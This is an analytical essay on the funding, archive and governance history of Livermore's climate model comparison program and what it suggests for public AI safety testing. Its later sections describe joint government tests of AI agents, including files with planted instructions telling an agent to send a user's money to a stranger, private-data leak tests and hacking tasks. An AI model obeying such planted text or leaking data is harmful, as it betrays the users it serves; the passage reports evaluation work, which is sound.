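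Roger Pielke, in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* (2026), argues that these teams have too much influence for a group accountable to nobody in particular. He counts about 200 people worldwide, concentrated at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. Of the 64 people who worked on the CMIP7 scenarios or their dataset, 21 had co-written at least one of the papers that established the earlier scenarios.

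Their choices have large consequences. More than 140 central banks and financial supervisors belong to a network whose climate scenarios come from some of the same modellers, with funding from foundations that campaign for lower emissions. Pielke complains that it is hard to find out who chooses the participants, who checks their work and whom they answer to, though he says explicitly that he is not alleging wrongdoing. He also thinks CMIP took far too long to retire RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario that he considers implausible.

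Few people know how to build these scenarios, so the same names are bound to recur, and Pielke could count them because they publish under their own names. CMIP's planners had also moved scenarios out of the compulsory core for CMIP6, partly because they are of little use for understanding how the climate works, and CMIP eventually dropped RCP8.5. But none of this explains who picks the authors or how an outsider could object, so Pielke's point about governance seems fair.

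Scenarios of future emissions have almost no bearing on Santer's findings, because fingerprint studies compare models with warming that has already happened. The scenarios do affect PCMDI's reputation, because most users will not distinguish the people who run the archive from the people who choose the scenarios.

### Models as black boxes

The 2020 history *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* contains a criticism closer to PCMDI's purpose. Ludovic Touzé-Peiffer and his two co-authors argue that CMIP made model output so easy to get that it created a growing gap between the people who build models and the people who use them. They examined 280 papers based on CMIP5 results. In 98 of these, researchers tried to explain why the models behaved as they did, but they only found relationships among the outputs, and none looked in detail at the approximations inside the models.

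Touzé-Peiffer and his colleagues also think CMIP has drawn effort towards the most complicated models. Every group wants its latest model ready for the next phase, and simpler models, which are easier to understand, get less attention.

A good match with observations can also be misleading, because modellers adjust uncertain numbers in their models until the results look right. One cited study showed that changing the speed at which ice crystals fall can correct a model's global energy balance. A model can therefore get the right total because two errors cancel out.

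Touzé-Peiffer and his colleagues defend CMIP by quoting Paul Edwards, who credits the comparisons with turning climate modelling from a craft practised in separate laboratories into a collective activity. CMIP6's planners also organised it around scientific questions, such as where the models' persistent errors come from, and one of its projects compares simple models with complicated ones. Groups continue to study their own models in detail. But Larry Gates wanted PCMDI to explain why models differ, and on this evidence the archive has been much more useful for identifying differences than for explaining them.

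### Errors that all the models share

Agreement among twenty climate models is weaker evidence than it seems, because modelling groups share pieces of code and many of the same ideas, so their models can all be wrong in the same way. The groups also volunteer, so the models were not chosen to cover the full range of possibilities. For India's summer monsoon, one set of CMIP5 models projected that rain would increase by 0.95 millimetres a day by the end of the century under high emissions, with a spread of 1.13 either way. Some scientists regard a spread like this as a minimum for the uncertainty, and nobody knows how much larger the uncertainty really is.

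The early carbon dioxide experiments all left out sulphate particles, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed this shared error. Comparing them with thermometer readings did, and a critic, Michaels, pressed the point.

Observations are also an imperfect test of the models. Many researchers compare CMIP models with reanalyses, which combine measurements with a weather model to fill the gaps. The weather model uses some of the same approximations as the climate models, so a reanalysis and a climate model can agree because they share a bias. Satellite records need corrections for drifting orbits and ageing instruments. One record, developed mainly by John Christy, a co-author of Douglass's paper, showed little warming of the lower atmosphere since 1979, while three others based on the same raw measurements showed substantially more.

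For fingerprint detection, the most worrying shared error would be in natural variability. If every model's temperature varied too little in its control run, chance would seem a less likely explanation for the observed changes than it really is, and adding more models of the same kind would not help. Tree rings and ice cores provide a rough separate check.

The vertical pattern is better protected against the charge that models were adjusted to fit the data. In 1967, Syukuro Manabe predicted that carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the upper atmosphere. The satellite record that Santer's team used to test this prediction began more than a decade later, so Manabe could not have adjusted his model to fit it.

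## Who could cut the program, and what happened when funding came under pressure

Ben Santer believes his group lost its funding because of one politically awkward paper. Even if he is wrong about the reason, his experience shows how easily PCMDI could lose money. Several people had power over its budget, most of them in Washington rather than at Livermore.

### How the money reaches PCMDI

Each year the president sends Congress a budget request. The House and Senate then write their own spending bills, which can differ greatly. The energy and water bill pays for both the NNSA's weapons work and the Office of Science. The Office of Science gives part of its money to BER, which divides it between biology and earth science. Some of the earth science money goes to modelling, which includes the smaller program that mainly funds PCMDI.

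Congress can cut BER's budget without mentioning PCMDI. The White House can ask for a cut or hold back money that Congress has approved. The department's managers can move money from one research group to another. Livermore employs the staff but has much less control over their funding.

PCMDI's own budget is hard to find. In the Department of Energy's *Biological and Environmental Research*, a chapter of the budget request for fiscal year 2027, the tables stop at modelling as a whole, which received $118.5 million in 2026. (The US fiscal year starts in October and takes its name from the calendar year in which it ends.)

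PCMDI listed 16 staff at Livermore in August 2025. At the $250,000 a year that Mello quoted for each Livermore professional in 1996, they would cost roughly $4 million a year. The real cost is surely higher after thirty years of inflation, and PCMDI also works with several universities, but the program probably still receives a small share of the modelling money. If so, it could lose most of its budget with little effect on any figure in the department's tables.

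PCMDI also seems to have come to depend on fewer funding sources. In 2013 it named two BER programs as its main funders, one for climate modelling and one for atmospheric research. By 2022 it named only the modelling program. BER's spending on earth and environmental science fell by 15% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, but modelling lost only about 2% of its money, while atmospheric research lost more than a quarter.

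### What the White House asked for and what Congress gave

The administration then proposed much bigger cuts. The figures below are in millions of dollars. Most come from the 2027 request and from the Department of Energy's request for 2026, which has a chapter of the same name. The House figures cover all of BER and come from summaries by the American Geophysical Union, AGU (2025) and AGU (2026).

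| Fiscal year | Stage | All of BER | Earth and environmental science | Modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Enacted | 900 | 433 | 111 |
| 2025 | Enacted | 870 | 369 | 109 |
| 2026 | Request | 395 | 88 | 30 |
| 2026 | House bill | 790 | – | – |
| 2026 | Enacted | 854 | 430 | 119 |
| 2027 | Request | 396 | 89 | 29 |
| 2027 | House bill | 800 | – | – |

For 2026 the administration asked for less than half of BER's previous budget and just over a quarter of its modelling budget. Congress instead cut BER by 2%, mostly from genomics, and increased the modelling budget by 8%.

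The administration asked for nearly the same cuts again for 2027. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) correctly reports a proposed 76% cut to modelling, but that figure understates the change because the department also wanted to merge atmospheric research, environmental research and data management into the modelling budget. The four together had about $264 million in 2026. The merged budget would have left $29 million for the work that continued, a cut of almost 90%.

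A House committee approved a much milder bill on 20 May 2026, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wright to discuss DOE budget with House Science, Space and Technology committee* (2026). The bill would give the Office of Science $8.53 billion, up from $8.25 billion in 2026, but would cut BER, which includes PCMDI, by 6%.

### Approved money may not arrive

Even when Congress approves money for research, scientists can't spend it if the White House withholds it. *Hot Takes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that although Congress largely ignored the cuts proposed for 2026, the administration has impounded, or withheld, approved funds. Harvey reported that the White House held back money for NASA science missions in February 2026, a month after Congress had passed the spending bill.

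There are hints of something similar at BER. The department wrote for 2025 that it "continued support" for software and data archives, but for 2026 that this activity "completes" its work, as though it were closing. Yet Congress seems to have given data management more money, about $10 million instead of $7 million. These figures are what remains after subtracting funding for the two large research facilities that share its budget.

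The wording may not mean much, because someone may have copied it from a request that Congress had rejected. The department also wrote that atmospheric research was closing out most of its work in 2025, then used nearly the same sentence for 2026. The published tables compare planned and current spending only for the large facilities, so they don't show whether the modelling money reached PCMDI.

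### The administration's reasons and the scientists' objections

For 2027, the White House wanted to "stop wasting Biological and Environmental Research resources on climate change" and spend the money on biotechnology and on models that use AI to help the energy industry. It called the research it was cutting "climate change and Green New Scam research", a play on the Green New Deal, a set of proposals from the American left for cutting emissions.

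The Department of Energy gave a more practical explanation. It wanted predictions a few weeks to a few years ahead, especially of water shortages, ice storms and conditions in the Arctic, because these affect where companies can build power plants and how well the grid works. An energy department could reasonably put such predictions ahead of long-term climate projections, but that explains a change of direction better than it explains such a large cut. Models that predict the next few years also need measurements of clouds and rainfall, and the department planned to close the facility that collects many of them.

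Andrew Dessler worried most about losing people. He told Undark, in *Earth Models Can Predict the Planet’s Future, But Not Their Own*, that it takes years to train a scientist and decades to produce a senior one. The department expected the 2027 request to reduce the number of scientists and other research staff that BER supports from 3,122 to 1,505. Proposed cuts would have meant more than 5,000 fewer researchers across the department's research, according to a briefing published by the Association of American Universities (AAU).

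Dessler also thought the administration wanted to get rid of science that could justify regulation. The budget documents can't prove this, although the timing of the department's 2025 climate review fits it. The White House objected to the subject of the research and did not claim that PCMDI or its neighbours did poor work.

### What the administration proposed for E3SM

In its 2026 request, the department wrote, "Any Energy Exascale Earth System Model (E3SM) activities involving climate are terminated." It put this sentence in the column for 2025, a year already under way, so it reads more like an announcement than a proposal. The 2027 request does not repeat the sentence in its description of the department's modelling work.

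The order makes little sense if taken literally. Yi Yao, a researcher at ETH Zurich who has used E3SM to study irrigation, told Undark that it would be very difficult to exclude climate from a model that includes the atmosphere. He accepted that some uses, such as river research, are not climate predictions. The department could presumably have stopped E3SM's long-term climate projections and allowed everything else.

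Something close to this seems to be happening, even though Congress rejected the cut. E3SM's *Decadal Vision (2026–2035)* (2026) describes a plan for a model that combines physical equations with AI to make predictions from three months to ten years ahead. The administration's 2026 request had called for almost exactly this, including the use of AI and predictions up to ten years out. Studies of how the climate responds to emissions over a century would need much longer simulations.

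Political pressure may not be the whole explanation. The Department of Energy started E3SM in 2014 partly because it cared more about energy than its partners at the National Center for Atmospheric Research did, and the power industry can use good forecasts of the next few years. AI is also making models much faster. But the match is close enough to suggest that the administration influenced E3SM's direction without getting the budget it wanted.

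Undark cites a May 2025 local newspaper report that Livermore had received orders to remove or reword certain terms, including "climate change", in everything it showed the public. The laboratory declined to comment on the report or give interviews about E3SM.

### How the archive left Livermore

Livermore had kept the CMIP data since the first phase. By 2021 its server held all of CMIP3, close to a petabyte of CMIP5 and about 90% of CMIP6, along with output from E3SM and sets of observations. The total was 7.3 petabytes in 29 million files.

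Hoffman (2023) told BER's advisers in *The Next Generation Earth System Grid Federation* that the collection was vulnerable because Livermore had it only on hard disks. Other centres had copies of parts of it, but rebuilding the collection from them would have been slow. In 2022 BER asked for full copies at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, two of the department's civilian laboratories. It wanted a more reliable service and wanted the data near supercomputers that could analyse it. The deadline was 30 September 2022, when the service contract for Livermore's storage hardware ended.

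*Automated, Reliable, and Efficient Continental-Scale Replication of 7.3 Petabytes of Climate Simulation* (Lacinski, Liming and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team copied the data. The network was fast enough to move everything in two weeks, but Livermore's storage could send only about 1.5 gigabytes a second. At that speed, sending two copies one after the other would take 116 days, or 58 days each.

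They therefore sent each file from Livermore only once, usually to Argonne. Argonne and Oak Ridge then copied from each other at up to 7.5 gigabytes a second. When Argonne was down for maintenance, Livermore sent files to Oak Ridge instead. The software calculated a short code from each file's contents at both ends and sent the file again if the codes differed.

The transfer took 77 days, from 15 February to 3 May 2022. Most of the problems were at Livermore, where the file system was misconfigured and some transfers kept failing. Afterwards a program checked for new data every day and copied it to the other two laboratories.

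Livermore's server kept running for another three years. In October 2024 it had an outage, and PCMDI's *LLNL ESGF-Node* (2024) directed users to servers at Oak Ridge and in Germany, Britain and Australia. CMIP then told users that the Livermore server would close in May 2025 because its hardware was reaching the end of its life. It shut down on 29 July.

### Whether funding explains the closure

The official reason, old hardware, is a believable explanation for why the Livermore server couldn't run forever, but it doesn't explain why nobody bought a new one.

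Much of the answer predates the recent cuts. A new team from Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore proposed rebuilding the American part of the data network. A panel of eight scientists reviewed the plan in August 2021, and the Department of Energy began funding it in fiscal year 2022. Hoffman expected CMIP7 to need about 100 petabytes, around four times as much as CMIP6, and the plan called for storing the data at the department's major computing facilities. Argonne and Oak Ridge have such facilities, but Livermore's moved to Berkeley in 1996.

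The timing also makes it less likely that the proposed cuts were the cause. According to The New Republic's *Trump Is Attacking Climate Science. Scientists Are Fighting Back*, the administration released its 2026 budget in May 2025. CMIP had already told users that Livermore would stop accepting new data on 7 April.

As late as April 2023, however, Hoffman's plan still included Livermore, with data moving automatically among all three laboratories. Somebody later decided that two were enough, or that a third would cost too much. The new administration took office in January 2025, so worry about future budgets could have influenced the final decision, but money was already tight. On the same day that Livermore stopped taking new data, CMIP closed CMIP6 to new submissions everywhere because it needed its "scarce resources" for CMIP7.

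The closure was most likely an ordinary decision to move a growing archive to laboratories with better equipment, perhaps made easier by a lack of money for new disks at Livermore. It could have done serious harm without the copies from 2022, which BER had paid for. The White House later tried to cut BER's funding in half.

The move still caused problems. After the shutdown, CMIP warned that the American and European search pages used separate catalogues and could give different results for the same search. A new system was supposed to fix this in July 2025, but CMIP postponed the launch to May 2026. CMIP also had no plans to include CMIP3 and CMIP5 in the new catalogue, so researchers who want the older data may have to get it directly from archives in Britain or Germany.

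### One petabyte in, fifteen petabytes out

Harvey reports that American modelling groups contributed about 1 petabyte of data to CMIP6 and gained access to about 15 in return. This agrees with the total of just over 16 petabytes, excluding copies, that Durack and colleagues give for CMIP6.

It is a good argument for international cooperation but a weaker one for continued American participation, because CMIP data are open to everyone. American scientists could download the other 15 petabytes even if the United States contributed nothing. There would be no archive if every country did this, but a single country could stop contributing for a while and still use the others' data.

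The United States would lose free testing as well as its influence over the data standards. Researchers all over the world examine the models in CMIP. An American government scientist, who asked Harvey for anonymity for fear of retaliation, said a model left out of this testing would suffer.

A copy of the data in the United States is also useful because moving 15 petabytes would take almost four months at the speed Livermore's storage reached in 2022. Durack told Harvey that the United States has more computing power than any other country, and that without a local copy it would be harder to use the data to train AI models. That argument might appeal to the administration, which wants more AI in its own earth science.

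### The position in late 2026

Durack was still on PCMDI's staff list in August 2025, but by March 2026 he had left for Western Australia. The list had 16 names, including an administrator and a systems manager, whereas Livermore had reported nearly two dozen scientists in 2013. Livermore may have counted differently, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Some of the people listed as former participants simply retired. Still, Durack had led the writing of the main history of CMIP and knew its data systems well, and losing him would hurt a group of any size.

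On paper, PCMDI's funding looks safer than the budget requests suggest. Congress approved more money for modelling in 2026, and the House bill for 2027 would leave most of BER's budget intact, but neither guarantees PCMDI a particular amount.

It is less clear whether the Department of Energy will contribute a model to CMIP7. In August 2024, E3SM (2024) said it was committed to running all the core experiments with its new model version and submitting the results. It also expected to run one scenario of future emissions several times, but not everything CMIP7 had requested. This was a modest promise from a group that normally submits the core experiments, some simulations that isolate single causes of climate change, and one or two scenarios.

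E3SM is still active. Its *Coupled 2026 Roadmap* (2026) includes a paper on a large set of historical simulations with the new version, and it is advertising jobs for young researchers. But historical simulations do not automatically count as a contribution to CMIP7, which has its own input data. E3SM's August announcement of its ten-year plan (2026) covered energy and water in the United States and did not mention CMIP7. The 2024 promise may still stand, but there is good reason to doubt it.

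The other American groups also had problems. Harvey reported that NASA expected to take part but didn't know how the withheld money would affect it. The National Center for Atmospheric Research was losing control of its supercomputing centre in Wyoming. John Dunne's group at GFDL planned to continue until told to stop, and the administration had allowed him to attend a CMIP workshop in Japan.

Harvey noted that CMIP7 will probably run for several more years, which leaves American agencies time to decide. They have much less time to influence the next IPCC report. CLIVAR, an international ocean and climate research program, gives 15 March 2027 as the deadline for that report. Later simulations could still be useful, but they would mostly miss the IPCC's assessment.

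### What continued because it was somewhere else

CMIP7 went ahead without waiting for the US government. On 16 November 2026, EERIE, a European project on detailed ocean models, held an online seminar about the first results. Its *All things CMIP7* (2026) lists speakers from Britain's Met Office, the University of Bremen and Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute, and mentions data that groups had already submitted or would soon submit.

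Much of what CMIP needs was already outside the United States. Centres in Germany, Britain, France and Australia run their own servers and search pages, funded by their own governments. Users could turn to these centres when the Livermore archive shut down, though the centres couldn't replace everything in it, because it was the most complete and up-to-date CMIP6 archive.

CMIP's coordinators also work elsewhere. Its international project office is in Oxfordshire, England, hosted by the European Space Agency, according to ESA's *What is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project?*. The office answers to WCRP. If BER were cut, the office might lose some American colleagues, but not its own budget. In the early 1990s, when PCMDI coordinated AMIP and held all its data, a similar cut could have stopped the whole comparison.

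CMIP kept some American expertise that moved abroad. Harvey reported that Durack was still on a panel that helps run CMIP after he moved to Australia. PCMDI did not benefit from this.

American institutions are also still involved in the project. CLIVAR plans a workshop on CMIP7 results for January 2027, with the main site at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, even though the White House plans to dismantle the center. Other groups are to meet in Taipei and Tokyo.

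### Whether the weapons laboratory was to blame

Weapons and climate research are both in the Department of Energy's budget, so weapons spending might have grown at the expense of climate research, though the budget requests alone don't show that it did. For 2027 the administration asked for $32.8 billion for the NNSA, an increase of $3.6 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Budget Request for the Department of Energy for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). That increase was about nine times the total it requested for BER.

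But the administration treated civilian institutions just as badly, though none of them does weapons work or shares a site with a weapons laboratory. ProPublica reported a proposal to cut 74% from the part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration that includes GFDL. In its 2026 budget, the White House proposed to abolish that office, cut NASA's earth science by about half, and cut the National Science Foundation's research on global change by 97%. When the plan to dismantle the National Center for Atmospheric Research came out, Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist at Texas Tech University, called the center "quite literally our global mothership", as PBS's *Trump administration moves to dismantle national climate research lab in Colorado* reported.

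Even the pressure over words was not peculiar to Livermore. A laboratory at the Colorado center recently dropped "Climate" from its name.

The civilian funder is hard to blame either. BER supported PCMDI for more than thirty years and arranged for copies of the archive before they were needed. PCMDI was vulnerable because it had almost no other source of money. A second funder in another department would have helped against a hostile manager or a bad budget year for BER, but probably not against a White House that was cutting climate research everywhere. A foreign funder might have helped even then, although it would have been unusual for one to pay staff inside an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

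National politics caused most of the damage, though Congress prevented the worst of it. If Congress had approved the 2026 request, PCMDI would have competed with the remains of several other programs for a share of $30 million. The uncertainty was probably harmful anyway. Scientists who expect to lose their jobs may leave before Congress votes, and foreign partners that need somewhere to store their data can't wait to find out whether an American server will be available.

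Livermore's wealth and permanence had helped to attract PCMDI in 1989, but they gave it little protection. The plentiful weapons money was not for climate research, so the laboratory could offer PCMDI's staff stable jobs only as long as someone else paid their salaries.

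## Which features of the program could carry over to public AI safety research

An AI safety program at Livermore would be closer to the laboratory's weapons work than PCMDI was, because that work now includes AI. The weapons designers had little use for a comparison of the world's climate models in 1989.

### What Livermore does with AI now

Livermore calls AI a core capability that supports the NNSA's mission. Its researchers use AI for nuclear deterrence and modernising the weapons stockpile, and also for fusion, new materials and manufacturing.

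The laboratory also describes some of its AI research in public. One team built a camera system that inspects 3D-printed parts layer by layer. Another built AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with some independence) to install software on supercomputers and fix it when it fails. A third made an assistant that works out how to display unfamiliar scientific data. The teams check that these tools work, but they are using AI to do science and engineering, whereas safety researchers would study when AI systems leak secrets, deceive their users or ignore instructions.

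Livermore has shown some interest in AI safety. LLNL (2024) wrote that commercial companies had yet to produce effective solutions to problems of AI safety and security. More recently, LLNL listed "trustworthy AI" among the highlights of its computing work, though the term is vague. PCMDI's published comparison of AI weather and climate models is a more concrete example of what the laboratory can do openly, although it tests how accurate the models are rather than how dangerous.

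A weapons laboratory is well placed to test whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the tester has to know which of the model's answers are right, and much of that knowledge is classified. But outsiders can't check the results, so this kind of national security testing would not count as public safety research.

### The Genesis Mission

Much of the Department of Energy's AI research now comes under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. Its goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), describes a race for dominance in AI and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents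 in a single secure platform.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. Livermore scientists lead ten and contribute to 19 others, in fields that include fusion, biology, quantum technology and earth science. In one project, Livermore's Peter Caldwell is helping to develop better starting conditions for the ocean and sea ice in E3SM. The aim, according to E3SM, is to improve forecasts of American water supplies from weeks to years ahead.

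Genesis also includes weapons work. Livermore describes Aires Tide, an NNSA project on new ways to design flight test vehicles, as an early example of Genesis in practice. Jamison (2026) reports in *The Genesis Mission* that the NNSA's part in the mission includes developing classified AI, and names Anthropic, Oracle and NVIDIA as partners of the department.

These partnerships could help a safety program meet the right people, but an agreement to use a company's model for science doesn't necessarily give the program the right to publish unflattering test results. The order requires the department to write standard agreements on sharing data and models and on protecting trade secrets. It also requires strict vetting of anyone who wants to use the platform, and compliance with export controls. Foreign AI researchers might have more trouble getting access than foreign modellers had in using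 Livermore's computers for AMIP.

### A civilian funder

BER's funding for PCMDI did not depend on the program's usefulness for weapons. BER has also funded other civilian science at Livermore, including a study of soil microbes described by LLNL (2026).

AI research has a partial equivalent. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, most Genesis money comes from the department's regular budget, and some of it pays for work that the Office of Science already funded. A 2025 law added $150 million for civilian use of AI in science and a separate $115 million for the NNSA. The department can therefore keep civilian and military AI money apart when Congress tells it to.

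It is less clear who in the Office of Science would want to pay for safety research. Carbon dioxide research was already part of the department's work when PCMDI began, but no one there is clearly responsible for finding faults in commercial AI systems. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, also leads Genesis, so he would be paying people to look for problems with the technology he is promoting. Zhang writes that Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. If those reports are right, a small safety budget could be diverted too.

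A better copy of the PCMDI arrangement would have a funder with no AI program of its own to defend. BER had a similar conflict of interest once it was funding E3SM, but a poor score for E3SM would have embarrassed BER much less than a damaging report on Genesis would embarrass the department now.

### Direction from outside

WCRP's committees decided what AMIP and CMIP would test, which made it hard for Livermore to choose experiments that suited it. The closest equivalent in AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024. Its ten members are government AI institutes or offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

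The network met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it finished its first shared guidance. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) summarises the guidance, which covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable, get a model to perform at its best and record what happened. PCMDI and the CMIP panels spent years on similar problems.

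But the network's members are government bodies, whereas climate scientists ran the WCRP committees. A change of policy can therefore take a country out of a test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States took part in the network's first two joint tests but not the third. The network also has no member from China or Russia, while AMIP had modelling groups from both.

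A safety program hosted at Livermore under Genesis would have even less outside direction. Under the Genesis order, the energy secretary sets priorities and the president's science adviser makes sure the work fits "national objectives". The order provides for international collaboration only where the science adviser considers it appropriate.

### Volunteers who keep control of their models

Climate groups kept their models, sent only their output and could refuse to take part, so PCMDI had to make it worth their while.

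AI companies also volunteer their models for testing. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let American and British government testers examine their models before release, as ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported. Microsoft said national security testing depends on expertise that government bodies have. The companies get some help in return, and presumably goodwill from governments that could regulate them.

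But a climate group that does badly in a comparison loses some prestige, while an AI company could lose customers. The company therefore has a stronger reason to insist on seeing the results first, or to agree only to tests it expects to pass. A program that depended entirely on companies' consent would have trouble publishing unfavorable results.

A government can also interfere when a company volunteers its models for testing. In September 2026, news reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the British institute said that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, a British minister announced that the institute was testing the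 latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The interruption may have been short, but no outside government could have stopped a French climate group from sending its results to Livermore.

Access to a model's output is also less useful in AI than it was in climate science. A tester who can only ask questions and read answers may see that a model leaks passwords without learning why. To find out, researchers often need the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that many rigorous audits can't rely on questions and answers alone. CMIP's users have a milder version of this problem when they try to explain why climate models differ.

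Open-weight models, whose developers release the parameters for anyone to download, would suit a public program best because researchers could study them without a company's permission. But a program limited to these models would leave out closed models that many people use.

### A common experiment for AI agents

The network's three published joint tests took place in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no later one. The third test, on agents, is the best documented.

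*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the exercise worked. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information. The organisers assembled about 160 tasks in English, mostly from public collections, and members translated them into eight other languages. The agents used simulated tools, such as email, so their mistakes could not hurt anybody.

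Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent failed these if it followed the planted instruction or refused the user's request. A third kind was ambiguous. If a user asked the agent to send a document to someone who shared a name with another contact, a safe agent would ask which person the user meant.

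Singapore ran two models through the tasks. Two other AI models marked the results, and then people who knew the languages did too. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier joint test, where models only held conversations, pass rates reached 99%. The two tests used different models and topics, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

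The AI markers were not good enough to replace people. They disagreed with the human markers on 23% and 28% of tasks, and in most languages they were too lenient.

A second part of the exercise, led by Britain, was closer to AMIP. Institutes from Britain, Australia and the European Union ran the same two open models on the same two public sets of hacking problems. They first used identical settings to make sure their systems were consistent, then each varied some settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process made almost no difference to its success. Faults in the test computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

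In AMIP each group ran its own model, but in the joint AI tests the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Canada wrote analyses in two languages for the second exercise, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third. Adan and colleagues found no record of either country running a model in any of the three exercises. They also report that automatic marking was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice problems in Kiswahili but had little control over the marking system.

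A well-equipped laboratory could let smaller AI institutes use its computers, as PCMDI did for modelling groups in AMIP, if its security rules permit outside users.

### Two institutes, one test

Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a simpler exercise, in which the South Korean and Singaporean institutes each ran the same 11 office tasks ten times on the same three models, for a total of 660 runs. The tasks included setting up accounts for new employees and handling refunds. The institutes wanted to know whether agents would leak private information during ordinary work, when nobody was trying to trick them.

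| Model | Fully safe runs, Singapore | Fully safe runs, Korea | Fully safe and correct, Singapore | Fully safe and correct, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| B (larger, open-weight) | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| C (smaller, open-weight) | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

The institutes in Singapore and Korea ranked the models in the same order, which is reassuring. But their safety scores for Model A differed by about 22 points, slightly more than the gap between Models A and B in Singapore. A company could have made its model look much safer just by choosing which institute tested it.

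Singapore AISI attributes the differences to the test set-up and to the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls what happens after each step. The scaffold plays roughly the same role in an AI test as sea temperature did in AMIP. Until everyone uses the same scaffold, nobody can be sure whether a difference comes from the models.

The safety scores could also be misread. An agent can't leak anything in an email it fails to send, so the institutes left out safety checks for steps the agent had not reached. In Korea this removed 82% of the checks for Model C, which had met only 7% of the conditions for doing its job correctly. On the remaining checks it scored about 60%, the same as Model B, so a careless reader could conclude that the two models were equally safe.

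### What to publish and where to keep it

PCMDI named every model in AMIP and published a description of each. The AI institutes published their methods, scores and, in Singapore's case, the tasks and testing software, but identified the models only as A, B and C. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, and the institutes were mainly trying to improve their methods. But a hospital choosing an AI system can't use results for unnamed models, and outside researchers can't easily repeat the test on the same model.

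Testers have better reasons to withhold other material. Canada's AI safety institute argues that testers should publish as much as they can about their purpose and methods but hold back details that would help someone make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or defeat a model's safeguards. It would also keep some test questions secret. AI developers train their models on huge amounts of internet text, so a model may learn the answers to a published test even if its developers didn't intend it.

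AI companies may become more open about test results. In November 2026, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed a French-led statement under which a public directory would hold the results of independent tests, except for sensitive ones. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The directory could come to resemble the CMIP archive, or contain little more than summaries acceptable to the companies.

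CMIP survived the closure of Livermore's server because other centres had the data. An AI archive could likewise keep copies of transcripts, scores and testing software in several countries. It could also store open-weight models. A closed model usually runs only on computers that its developer controls, so if the developer withdraws it, other researchers can still read the archived results but cannot repeat the tests or run new ones.

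The people who know how to run the tests also need backups. If only Britain and Singapore can run a joint exercise, losing either would do serious damage. The Korean test is encouraging because it gave a second institute practice in running the whole exercise.

### A shared test on AMIP's pattern

Suppose a program at Livermore wanted to compare how well five AI models, three open-weight and two closed, protect private information during office work. The table shows how the organisers could adapt AMIP's arrangements.

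| | AMIP | The AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the protocol | A WCRP working group, with PCMDI and the modellers | A panel of government institutes and university researchers; companies can comment but have no veto |
| Who runs it | Each group runs its own model, in some cases on Livermore's computers | Two institutes separately run all five models |
| What stays the same | Sea temperatures, sea ice, sunlight and carbon dioxide | Tasks, tools, scaffold and time limits |
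| What outsiders get | Monthly results and descriptions of the models | Model names and versions, transcripts, scores and testing software |
| What outsiders don't get | The models, and at first the six-hourly results | Closed models' parameters, working methods of defeating safeguards, and a reserve set of tasks |

The biggest change is in who runs the models, because a company that ran its own test could adjust its model until it passed, or repeat the test and report only the best result. Climate modellers also adjust their models, but outsiders can compare the output with measurements of the real climate. There are no equivalent measurements of how an AI agent should behave, so the organisers would have to write down the right behaviour for each task in advance.

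If two institutes each tested five models on 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each task, they would produce 10,000 transcripts. An AI marker could score them all, and people could check 1,000. In the test by South Korea and Singapore, people and the AI marker disagreed on 18% of the safety judgements they both made.

Errors like that can make real differences between models look smaller. Suppose one model is safe in 60% of its runs and another in 40%, and the AI marker mislabels 18% of the safe runs and 18% of the unsafe ones. The first model's measured score is 0.60 × 0.82 + 0.40 × 0.18, or 56.4%. The second model's is 0.40 × 0.82 + 0.60 × 0.18, or 43.6%. The measured gap is about 13 points, while the true gap is 20. The human checks would let the organisers estimate the error rate and correct for it, separately for each language if the marker is less accurate in some.

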